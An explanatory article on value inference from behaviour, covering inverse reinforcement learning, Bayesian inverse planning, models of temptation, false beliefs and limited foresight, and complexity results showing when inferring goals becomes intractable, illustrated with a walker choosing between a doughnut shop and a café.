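# The computational cost of modelling bounded human decision-making when inferring values from behaviour

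## What does inferring values from behaviour require?

Value inference means estimating what a person wants or cares about from evidence such as their actions or their answers to questions. Economists use sales and trades to infer what car owners want from a car. Engineers build value inference into recommender systems, route planners and robots, and psychologists study how ordinary people infer one another's values. Observers see only behaviour, which depends on what a person wants, what they believe and how well they turn the two into a decision. People look only a few steps ahead, forget things, act on false beliefs and give way to impulses. Researchers call decision-making under limits of time, memory, attention or computation *bounded rationality*. An observer who ignores it will treat some mistakes as evidence of what the person wants.

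Predicting what people will do is often easier than inferring what they value, and for some purposes it is enough. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example where it is not enough, in which a person smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict that person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Knowing what people value also helps when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of two fields that infer preferences from choices, uses the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past behaviour doesn't show what a lower tax would do. Economists can still simulate a lower tax by estimating what car owners want.

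*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its present form in machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score over situations or actions, from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell intended IRL for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which few would claim of people in general.

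In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked how people infer what others want from how they behave. In their opening example, a woman walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, finished an errand, or simply be moving erratically. They proposed that an onlooker chooses between such explanations by inverse planning, which means running a planner for each hypothesis about a person's goals, rewards or beliefs and comparing the results with what the person did. In their first experiment, 16 volunteers watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. The researchers then compared those ratings with the probabilities that their models computed.

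The terms "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) and "inverse planning" overlap, and usage varies. Evans and colleagues treat them as one approach in two technical settings. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses "inverse planning" only for work that models both the reward and the hidden thinking behind an action. The simplest view is that IRL is the machine-learning form of inverse planning. Economists independently developed similar mathematics, which they call dynamic discrete choice.

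### A walker and a doughnut

An example adapted from Evans and colleagues illustrates most of the ideas. A person sets out on foot to get something to eat. There is a vegetarian café at the end of the street and a doughnut shop on the way to it. The person stops at the doughnut shop and buys a doughnut.

The same purchase can have several explanations, which call for different responses. Most obviously, the walker may like doughnuts better. But the walker may also prefer the café and not know that it is open today, or may prefer the café, set out for it knowing it is open, and give in to temptation at the doughnut shop's door. A helpful assistant would suggest more doughnut shops to somebody who likes doughnuts, give the café's opening hours to somebody who does not know them, and suggest another street to somebody who keeps giving in.

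The original version has more buildings, with two branches of the doughnut chain and a noodle shop beside the café. The mistaken beliefs in that version are about the noodle shop and the nearer doughnut branch. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the walker's path in their own words, people commonly gave the same kinds of explanation: a preference, a false belief or a temptation.

Researchers usually describe such a scene as a Markov decision process so that a computer can work on it. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means where the walker stands and which places are open. An *action* is something the walker can do in that state, such as continuing down the street or entering the shop. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The reward function, R(s, a), scores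 taking action a in state s. Baker and colleagues use golf as an example. The state includes the current hole and the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and type of shot, and each stroke carries a one-point penalty.

A reward function does not settle what to do, because the merit of one step depends on the steps that can follow it. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), includes those later steps:

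Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the café is worth 10 points to the walker, a doughnut is worth 6, and the rest of the walk takes away 3. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, entering the shop has a Q of 6 and walking on has a Q of 10 − 3 = 7, so a walker who works this out correctly passes the shop. A walker with the same reward function who believes the café has only a one in five chance of being open calculates the value of walking on as 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, and buys the doughnut.

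The *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward function and beliefs into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines it as a function from reward functions to policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. A perfect planner always picks the action with the highest Q. A more human planner might look only two steps ahead, or lose track of something the person saw a minute ago.

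### Bayes' rule and the model of the person

Planning runs from values to actions. Inference has to run the other way, and Bayes' rule is the standard means of doing it:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a candidate reward function R after the observer has seen the actions. P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before the observer sees them. P(actions | R) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with reward function R would take those actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate and then rescales the results to add up to one. Baker and colleagues use the same rule with goals in place of reward functions.

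An observer can start from a rough guess at the prior, but the reward function alone does not determine the likelihood. An observer who knows that the café is worth 10 to someone and a doughnut 6 still needs a planner to work out how often that person stops for a doughnut. The choice of planner can change the answer completely.

How strongly a doughnut purchase indicates a preference for doughnuts depends on what the observer assumes about the walker's beliefs and self-control. In an example with invented figures, the walker is equally likely at the start to prefer doughnuts or the café. If the walker knows the café is open and takes the preferred option nine times in ten, the stop has a likelihood of 0.9 under the doughnut hypothesis and 0.1 under the café hypothesis, so the posterior probability that the walker prefers doughnuts is 0.9. If the walker believes the café is shut, someone with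 either preference would stop nine times in ten, so the posterior stays at 0.5 and the purchase is no evidence of preference. If the walker knows the café is open but temptation would make a café lover stop on six trips in ten, the posterior is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6.

An observer who does not know which planner applies has to average over them. Armstrong and Mindermann write the likelihood of a policy π as

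P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where p runs over the possible planners and P(p) is the probability that the observer gives to each. Without P(p), they point out, the likelihood is undefined. They compare this with Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" without some further assumption. If the walker's three possible conditions are equally probable, a café lover's chance of stopping averages about 0.53, and the posterior for doughnuts comes to about 0.63. That figure owes a good deal to the assumption about people.

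The observer can, however, learn about the planner and the rewards together. Evans and colleagues describe each hypothetical person by what the person likes and believes about the world, how strongly, if at all, the person favours the near future, and how noisy the person's choices are. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over combinations of these properties, so the observer can weigh a liking for doughnuts against ignorance and temptation as explanations of the same choice. Many systems use a much simpler model, Boltzmann rationality, which treats departures from the best action as random noise.

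### Computing time, specification and ambiguity

Even an observer who accepts all this can fail to find out what the walker values, and for reasons that need different remedies.

The most obvious requirement is computing time. In its plain form, inverse planning runs the planner once for every candidate. Rawat and Rust note that inference in both economics and IRL requires solving the decision process repeatedly, when a large one is hard to solve even once. Planning a trip along the walker's street is easy, but if five unknown quantities each have ten possible settings, the observer has to work out how 100,000 hypothetical people would plan it. Hidden mental states require further computation. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models agents with faulty memories, derives an inference rule that sums over the sequences of memories the agent might hold, and this sum gets longer as time passes.

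Someone also has to specify the planner, and a faster computer doesn't help them know what to include. Armstrong and Mindermann list time-inconsistency, loss aversion and "hundreds of others" among the known biases, then add forgetfulness and limited planning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that models based on current knowledge of human rationality may omit important biases, and so produce wrong predictions and inferences. A mismatch between the assumed model and how the person really decides is called *misspecification*. An observer whose model leaves out temptation can't infer that temptation explains the stop for doughnuts, however long the calculation runs, and will attribute it to a liking for doughnuts, a false belief or noise.

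The woman in the street is an example of the same thing. In the simplest model that Baker and colleagues consider, a person has one fixed goal, so the observer can explain the woman's turn only as erratic movement. A second model allows goals to change, and a third allows errands on the way to the final goal. Each addition gives the observer another possible explanation, but someone had to think of it and build it into the model.

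Ambiguity can remain even when the observer has unlimited computing power and the right planner is among the candidates. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same behaviour, observing that behaviour won't change their relative odds from those in the prior. Ng and Russell identified a simple form of this problem, which they called degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the observer sees.

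Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. For example, doubling every score changes none of the walker's choices. Better evidence can resolve other cases. If the walker learns that the café is open and from then on goes straight past the doughnut shop, ignorance becomes the more likely explanation for the first trip. Ambiguity is harder to resolve when a change in the planner cancels out a change in the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an extreme case, in which a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and reliably acts against their own wishes. This person buys the same doughnut on every trip as someone who loves doughnuts and acts competently on that desire. *Identifiability* refers to whether unlimited data would single out one reward function, given the observer's assumptions.

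Reducing one of these obstacles can make another worse. For example, adding temptation to the planner corrects an omission in the model, but it also lengthens the computation and gives the observer another way to explain the same purchase. Leaving temptation out saves time, but the observer may then reach a confident but false answer.

### Behaviour and explicit input

The observer could also ask people what they want. *Explicit input* is information that people give on purpose about what they want, such as comparisons, ratings, corrections, instructions and answers to questions. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) explains that information retrieval, the study of search systems, drew a similar distinction earlier, between explicit and implicit feedback. People who give explicit feedback know that a system will interpret it, while implicit feedback comes from people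 doing a task of their own, who may not know that a system is learning from them. The walker, for example, bought the doughnut to eat it, and any information in the purchase is a by-product.

Some cases are hard to assign to either category. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) classes pushing a robot into the correct position as an implicit correction, and naming a better action as an explicit one. If purpose is the test, both are explicit input, since the person pushing the robot means to correct it. Demonstrations on request are harder to classify. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a demonstration explicit when the person enters the actions directly, and implicit when a robot has to watch the person's movements. The person may intend to inform in both cases, but an observer still needs a model of how the person chose the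 actions to infer the reward function behind them, so demonstrations belong with behaviour when the subject is computational cost.

Explicit input still requires a likelihood, because an answer is also an act, and Bayes' rule requires the probability that someone with given values would answer that way. But answers are usually much easier to model than other behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out one reason, which is that a person making a typical comparison chooses between two given courses of action, whereas a person giving a demonstration has no explicit set of options. The observer of a demonstration then has to consider everything else the person might have done. If the walker is asked to choose between the café and the doughnut shop, there are only two possible replies and no route to plan. Asking does take some of the walker's time, unlike watching from across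 the street.

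## Why is inverting a planner expensive, and when is it provably intractable?

Inverse planning runs a planner for every candidate goal, so the computation needed for an exact answer depends on the number of candidates, G, the planning effort for each step, B, and the number of observed steps, T. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) puts it at O(GBT), which means it grows in proportion to the product of the three. In the paper's model, the imagined person searches ahead for at most B rounds, takes a step, and then continues searching from the new position, building on the earlier estimates.

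They tested the model on Block Words, a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer tries to guess the word early. They set B to 100, and in the largest of their 16 scenarios the blocks could spell 807 English words, so G was 807. Inferring the word from ten moves in that scenario takes up to 807 × 100 × 10 = 807,000 rounds of search, which is not much for a computer. Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the work, so the computation can become expensive outside a game, where G and B can be much larger.

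### How G and B grow

The walker in the doughnut example may have several goals at once, such as eating, posting a letter and avoiding a neighbour. If the walker may have any combination of 10 possible goals, the observer has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to plan for. With 30 goals, there are about a billion. At a thousandth of a second per combination, planning takes about one second for 10 goals, 12 days for 30 and 36,000 years for 50. Block Words shows the same growth on a small scale, since 9 to 11 blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 words.

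There are more possible reward functions than goals. The maze that Baker and colleagues used had only three marked goals, but if each of its 153 squares could independently be attractive or not, there would be 2^153 (about 10^46) possible reward functions.

B grows for a similar reason. A perfect planner generally needs to know how good each state is, and each relevant feature of the world multiplies the number of states. Suppose the walker can stand at 20 places along the street. If three shops may each be open or closed, there are 20 × 2^3 = 160 states. With twenty shops there are about 21 million.

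Planning is harder still under partial observability, when the person can't see everything that matters. If the walker doesn't know which shops are open, the best next step depends on how likely they think each shop is to be open, so the planner has to plan over beliefs as well as positions. Even if it rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, twenty shops allow more than 10^20 combinations of beliefs at every position. The planner also has to account for what the walker might learn on the way, because a detour to a corner with a view of the café can be worth the extra steps.

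Capping B keeps the computation for planning manageable, but it also means assuming a limit on how far ahead the person thinks. Someone who thinks further ahead than that will do things the model doesn't predict, and the observer may attribute those actions to the wrong goal.

### Planning inside a sampling loop

When there are too many reward functions to list, an observer can sample them. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They represent a reward function as one number for each of N states, and they make the likelihood of an observed action proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and α sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

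Bayes' rule then gives the posterior up to a constant, but finding the constant would mean adding up over every possible reward function. Sampling avoids this because it only needs the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward function R and solve the planning problem for it.
2. Pick a neighbour of R, in which the rewards differ slightly.
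3. Calculate the action values under the neighbour's rewards. If the current policy is no longer the best one, plan again.
4. Move to the neighbour with probability min(1, P(neighbour)/P(R)), where P is the posterior. Otherwise stay at R.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and average the results to estimate the rewards.

A planner therefore runs inside a sampler. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by planning again only when the best policy changes, and by starting from the old policy, which is usually close to the new one. The algorithm still has to calculate a value for every state and action at every step. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that standard Bayesian IRL may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. They propose sampling action values and deriving the rewards from them, which takes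 much less computation.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that if every reward function is equally likely at the start, the sampler comes within an error ε of the right distribution in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change which policy is best, so they consider this condition harmless, but the scale of the rewards does affect the likelihood. With α fixed, smaller rewards mean that the assumed person chooses more nearly at random, so each observed action carries less evidence. If the largest reward instead stays the same size as the world grows, the same proof gives a bound that rises exponentially with N. The sampler may still be fast, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

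Even the favourable bound depends on N, the number of states. Ramachandran and Amir ran their main experiments on random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states. They also tried adventure games, whose states they describe with yes/no features such as whether the player has a key and whether a door is locked. Ten such features give 1,024 states and an N² of about a million, while thirty give an N² of about 10^18.

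### What complexity theory adds

These counts show that the obvious methods are slow, but somebody might find a better one. Computer scientists use complexity theory to study whether any method could be fast. They call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate the difference between polynomial and exponential time with two algorithms, one needing n² operations for an input of size n and the other 2^n. At size 20, the first takes 4 milliseconds and the second takes 10.5 seconds. At size 50, the first takes 25 milliseconds and the second takes more than 130,000 days.

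An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all of those problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (2010), Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues apply this theory to inverse planning. They treat each of Baker and colleagues' models as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly affect others. Each action depends on the current state and a goal, and each state depends on the previous state and action. The observer sees the states and actions and tries to infer the most probable values of the goals.

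In general that problem is NP-hard, but it is tractable for networks with a small *treewidth*. To find the treewidth, one sorts the variables into overlapping groups, or bags, and links the bags into a tree. Any two directly related variables must share a bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, in the arrangement that makes that bag as small as possible. An algorithm can then work through the tree, processing every combination of values within each bag. Its work grows exponentially with the size of the bags, but observing for longer adds more bags without making them larger.

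Baker and colleagues' three models all have small bags. The model with one fixed goal needs four variables in a bag: the goal, the current state, the current action and the next state. The model with changing goals needs five, and the model with errands needs six. Blokpoel and colleagues list the treewidths as 4, 5 and 6. Blokpoel (2010), a thesis also called *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, subtracts one from each bag size and gives 3, 4 and 5. Under either convention, the treewidth is at most 6 however long the person's path is, and all three models are tractable.

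Blokpoel attributes this partly to the simple experiments for which Baker and colleagues designed the models. The person in the maze sees everything, states and actions are simple, and nobody pursues two goals at once. Blokpoel's counterexample to the last assumption is a boy whose mother hears his stomach rumble. He goes to the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and happily eats a candy bar, and she concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. One could treat each combination of wishes as a single goal, but each added wish would then double the number of possible goals.

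### Many goals at once

Blokpoel and colleagues therefore extended the model to allow any number of simultaneous goals, and proved that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. Their proof translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a story about a person with goals. The puzzle consists of yes/no variables and a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". Their example has five variables and two clauses:

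(G1 or not G2 or not G3) and (G3 or G4 or not G5)

To solve it, one has to find a set of yes and no values that makes every clause true. 3SAT is NP-hard.

In the translation, each variable becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each clause becomes an action. The person takes an action with probability 1 if their goals make its clause true, and with probability 0 otherwise. The states form a chain that stays "true" only as long as the person has taken every action so far. The observer sees the person take every action.

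Five goals make 32 combinations. The first action rules out the four in which the person has G2 and G3 but not G1, and the second rules out the four in which the person has G5 but neither G3 nor G4. If all combinations were equally likely beforehand, the remaining 24 are equally likely now. An algorithm for finding the most probable combination has to return one of these, and each of them solves the puzzle. If a puzzle has no solution, the combination returned will fail a quick check. Translating a puzzle into a goal-inference problem takes little time, so a fast algorithm for inferring many goals would also solve every 3SAT puzzle fast.

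The clauses are easy to check by hand when there are only two goals. The problem becomes difficult with dozens of goals and overlapping clauses, because each action rules out some combinations of goals but leaves no obvious way to find those that remain.

### Which restrictions help

Every variable in the translation has only two possible values, so the same proof shows that limiting each variable to a few values isn't enough to make the problem tractable.

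Blokpoel and colleagues (2010) also argue that the problem stays hard even with a single observation, because one action could represent the whole formula. This argument has a gap, since the probability of that action would depend on every goal at once. A table of those probabilities needs a row for each combination of goals, which is about a billion rows for thirty goals. Writing it down therefore takes exponential time, and Blokpoel's own thesis says that descriptions that grow this way are not allowed in complexity analysis. The argument needs a more compact way to describe the action's probabilities.

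The claim itself still appears in the 2013 journal version, *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* by Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues. According to Zeppi and Blokpoel, that paper shows that inference remains intractable even if the number of observed actions, the number of actions available at each step and the number of values per goal are all small. They report that the same is true if the number of goals is limited instead of the number of values per goal.

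Limiting both the number of goals and the number of values per goal makes inference tractable. In 2010 Blokpoel and colleagues presented a small number of goals as sufficient, but they had already assumed that every variable has a bounded number of values. The journal version makes the limit on values an explicit condition. This limit matters because three goals with a thousand possible values each have about a billion combinations, about as many as thirty yes/no goals.

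The other tractable case is when each goal variable can take only a few values and the best explanation is very probable. An algorithm can then build combinations of goal values one variable at a time and drop any partial combination that is already less probable than the best explanation. Few combinations remain at each step because their probabilities add up to at most one.

The method works if "probable" refers to the joint probability of the goals and the behaviour, which can't be higher than the prior probability of the goals, but not if it refers to the posterior. Even when the evidence completely determines the answer, an observer may have no practical way to find it. For example, a 3SAT puzzle with exactly one solution gives that solution a posterior probability of one, but there is no known fast way to find it.

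All of these results leave out the computation needed for planning. They start from a network whose tables already give the probability of each action in each state for each goal. In the 3SAT proof, the table entries come directly from the clauses, but in inverse planning they have to be computed by running a planner. The fixed-goal model is tractable only in the sense that the observer can infer the goal quickly once the planning is done. On the street with twenty shops, that planning covers 21 million states for each goal. With many simultaneous goals, inference would be hard even if planning took no computation.

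### Does approximation get round the problem?

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation does not, in general, make Bayesian inference tractable. Many researchers who model the mind with Bayes' rule accept that exact inference is intractable but hold that people, or computers, can approximate it. The paper cites proofs that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum. For any fixed threshold between 0 and 1, it is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose posterior probability reaches that threshold.

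They recognise that this seems to contradict experience, since approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well. They argue that the algorithms do so only on inputs for which the problem is tractable anyway. They recommend identifying what those inputs have in common, such as a small treewidth, and making it an explicit part of the model. Blokpoel adds that if people really use an approximation, then the approximation is the proper model of what they do, and one has to ask whether the approximation is itself tractable.

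*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, August 2026) shows more precisely where sampling helps. It considers a decision-maker who must choose an action after seeing a signal that depends on a hidden state of the world. The decision-maker knows how the process works and can simulate it, but has no table of each signal's likelihood. Liu's examples include an investor reading a company's accounts and a regulator reading drug trial results. An observer with a program that simulates a person is in the same position, with the person's values as the hidden state and their behaviour as the signal.

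Liu proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time procedure always makes the best choice unless one action is best whatever the hidden state. This holds even with only two possible signals and two possible hidden states. An assistant trying to infer whether a walker prefers doughnuts or the café from whether the walker stopped can therefore face an intractable problem even when G equals 2.

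The difficulty comes from randomness inside the process. If the walker's attention may lapse at any of 50 moments, there are 2^50 patterns of lapses, and the likelihood of a stop is the sum of the probabilities of all the patterns that lead to one. Liu's proof encodes a logical formula in this kind of randomness, so that the best action depends on whether more than half of the random patterns make the formula true. Blokpoel and colleagues assume that such likelihoods are already available, so Liu's result covers computation that theirs leaves out.

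Liu shows that even approximation is intractable if the decision-maker wants a guarantee that holds after every signal and is better than what they would get by ignoring the signal and always taking the same action. This again assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

Sampling becomes useful if the decision-maker will settle for good results on average, accepts a small chance that the method fails, and faces a limited number of possible signals. The method is to simulate the process many times for each hidden state and count how often each signal appears. For K possible signals, the number of simulations it needs for each state grows in proportion to

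(K + log(1/δ)) / (1 − c)²

where c is the share of the best possible payoff that the decision-maker wants and δ is the chance of failure. If the observer records only whether the walker stopped, K is 2 and the method is cheap. If the observer records a path of 20 steps with four possible directions at each, K is about a trillion. Recording behaviour in less detail is one way to make sampling affordable, though the observer then throws away evidence.

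### Worst cases and ordinary people

All of these proofs concern the worst case. A problem is intractable in this sense if no algorithm is fast on every input, even if the hard inputs are rare. Liu notes that, despite the 2026 result, a particular process may be easy to handle, for example because a computer can calculate its likelihoods directly. An algorithm that takes exponential time in the worst case may also be fast on small problems, and a polynomial-time algorithm may be too slow to use.

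The hard cases in the proof by Blokpoel and colleagues aren't very realistic. Their 3SAT construction gives a person dozens of unrelated goals and makes every action a strict logical test of up to three of them. The proof doesn't show that a planner making sensible choices in everyday situations would ever produce such a pattern. Real goals tend to be related. Someone who wants to bake a cake probably also wants flour and eggs, and an observer who knows this has far fewer combinations of goals to consider.

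Even if all of this is true, Kwisthout and colleagues could still ask which features of ordinary behaviour make it easy to interpret. One possible answer is that people pursue only a few goals at a time. Blokpoel used the 2010 results to predict that observers will become slow or inaccurate when a person has many goals and no combination of them stands out.

Culture is another candidate, since the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has proposed that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and therefore easier to understand. Zeppi and Blokpoel checked this proposal against the complexity results and found it incomplete. These practices might limit how many goals people pursue at once or how many actions they have to choose from, but every known tractable case also needs a limit on the number of values each goal can take. Zeppi and Blokpoel found no proposed cultural mechanism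 that would impose this limit.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found some evidence of how people cope with this difficulty. In a task called Block Words, they asked 100 people to guess which word was being spelled as lettered blocks were stacked. They compared the guesses with exact inference over all 807 possible words and with an algorithm that samples only a few words suggested by the letters already stacked. The sampling algorithm was about as accurate as exact inference and matched people's guesses slightly better, with an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for exact inference. However, 807 words are few enough to check one by one, so the experiment doesn't test the sizes at which exact inference becomes impractical. When the first moves suggested the wrong word, both the people and the sampling algorithm tended to keep favouring it even after later moves had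 made it unlikely.

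## What do realistic models of human decisions add to the cost?

Modelling human limits takes more computation because the observer has more hypotheses to test and the planner often takes longer to run for each one. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate reward functions. If the observer knows how the person plans, inverse planning takes 1,000 planner runs. If the person's patience, foresight and attention are also unknown, and each has ten possible settings, it takes 1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 runs, or a million. At a hundredth of a second per run, the total time rises from ten seconds to almost three hours. If the more realistic planner is also 20 times slower, the total is more than two days.

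### Temptation

Temptation complicates planning because the value of a reward then depends on how soon it arrives. A common formal model of this is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward that is d steps away counts for only

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value. The constant k measures how strongly the person favours the present. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $80 in eight days to $70 in seven, but changes their mind when the seventh day comes and takes the $70. The constant γ in the action-value formula can't produce this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay.

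The same thing can happen to the walker. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 and is four minutes away, the café is worth 10 and is six minutes away, and k is 1 per minute. To keep the sums short, we give the walk itself no penalty. At the start, the doughnut counts for 6/5 = 1.2 and the café for 10/7 = 1.43, so the walker sets out for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnut counts for its full 6 and the café for only 10/3 = 3.33, so the walker stops there.

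The walker's choice depends on whether they foresee this change of mind. Evans and colleagues distinguish *naive* agents, who expect their future selves to keep to today's priorities, from *sophisticated* agents, who predict their own changes of mind. Suppose a side street also leads to the café in seven minutes without passing the doughnut shop. A naive walker values the café at 1.43 by the main street and 10/8 = 1.25 by the side street, so they take the main street and end up with a doughnut. A sophisticated walker predicts that the main street will end in a doughnut, worth only 1.2 from the starting point, so they take the side street.

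The planner therefore has to simulate the walker's future selves. The program that Evans and colleagues wrote has two functions that call each other. One calculates each action's probability from the values of the available actions, and the other calculates those values by predicting later actions. The program uses dynamic programming, which stores and reuses results to avoid working through every possible path separately, but it has to store a result for every combination of state and delay. The street with three shops has 160 states, so 20 possible delays make 3,200 combinations.

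The observer also doesn't know k or whether the walker is naive, and the rewards that would explain the walker's behaviour depend on both. If the café is worth 10 and k is 1, a naive walker will set out for the café and then stop for a doughnut only if the doughnut is worth between about 3.3 and 7.1, a range that changes with k.

### False beliefs

If the walker may have false beliefs, the planner has to cover beliefs as well as positions. Suppose the walker's confidence that a shop is open can range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With three shops, there are 11^3 = 1,331 possible beliefs. Combined with 20 positions along the street, these give 26,620 states, compared with 160 for someone who knows which shops are open. If the walker is also subject to temptation, 20 possible delays raise the total to 532,400. The planner has to repeat the work for each candidate reward function.

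Evans and colleagues included both temptation and false beliefs in one model. They also treated as unknown whether the person discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. They divided the continuous quantities, such as the discount rate k, into a grid and calculated the probability of every combination exactly. This is possible for a few restaurants on a small map, but each new unknown multiplies the number of combinations.

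They then ran three experiments to see whether people interpret behaviour in the same way. In the first, 120 people saw a walker who knew which restaurants were open and had twice gone to the vegetarian café. One group then saw the walker head for the café but eat at a doughnut shop beside the route, and the other saw the walker reach the café by a longer route. Each group rated four explanations. The first group rated giving in to temptation highest, and the second rated avoiding temptation highest.

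In the second experiment, 31 people explained one path and 40 the other, without knowing what the walker liked or knew. Explanations based on preferences or false beliefs ranked above temptation. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of values for which temptation produces these paths, as in the doughnut calculation above.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, taking the long way round to get there. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of people agreed, with a margin of error of seven points that makes their result compatible with an even split. A model without temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Because the walker was fictional, the experiments could test whether the model matched people's judgements, but not whether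 either was right about someone's values. Evans and colleagues name a better standard of comparison and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

### Limited foresight, memory and attention

A planner with limited foresight can require less computation than a perfect one, because it examines fewer possibilities. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people who are new to a game search much less deeply than models of expert play, which may evaluate thousands of positions before a move. If everyone looked exactly two steps ahead, inverse planning would require less computation than it does with a perfect planner.

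Observers don't know how many steps ahead someone plans, and the number can change from one problem to the next. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's initial plans for routes to collect gems with those of planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. The best fit was the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve the problem. An observer therefore can't measure someone's planning depth on one problem and assume it applies to the others. Trying all eight depths on each of ten problems takes 80 planner runs for each reward function, compared with ten if the depths are known.

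Detailed models have many such unknowns. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* studies how damage to part of the frontal lobe affects planning. It fits ten parameters to each person's moves in a two-player game. They include the threshold for dropping unpromising moves, the chance of ending the search, the chance of overlooking a feature of the board, and the chance of a lapse. With ten settings for each parameter, a full grid would have ten billion points, so the researchers use an optimisation algorithm to search for the best fit.

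The researchers then convert the ten parameters into three summary measures, which give more consistent results when the same person takes the test again. To do this, they simulate the person's play ten times on each of 5,482 positions. They can assume that the players want to win, which makes their task easier in one respect than value inference, where the goals are also unknown.

The observer also can't see when lapses and short-sighted plans happen. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models a person who repeatedly searches ahead for a limited number of steps and then carries out the resulting plan. The number of steps varies at random each time. The person may also take a wrong action by accident or briefly confuse one goal with another, for example by spelling "paer" instead of "pear". If the person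 plans five times and each search can have any of ten lengths, there are 100,000 possible sequences of search lengths, even before counting the other mistakes.

Alanqary and colleagues consider the exact posterior intractable, so they approximate it with a particle filter. This method simulates many hypothetical people and concentrates on those whose behaviour fits what the observer has seen. For a maze where a character collects one of three gems, they used 300 simulated people per run and averaged ten runs. The experiment had 16 paths, so each setting of the model's parameters required 48,000 simulated people, and they tried a grid of settings.

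The model's inferences about which gem the character wanted correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. Without limited planning, the model matched their judgements less well on paths where the character had planned badly, but slightly better on paths with only accidental steps. The researchers designed these paths and tuned the model to match onlookers' judgements, so the correlation is stronger evidence of how people interpret mistakes than of how they make them.

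### Deciding how much to think

In all of these models, someone still has to specify the person's limits. *Resource rationality* is a way to derive them by assuming that people make the best use of limited cognitive resources. Each step of thought carries a penalty in the model, and the person keeps thinking as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs that penalty.

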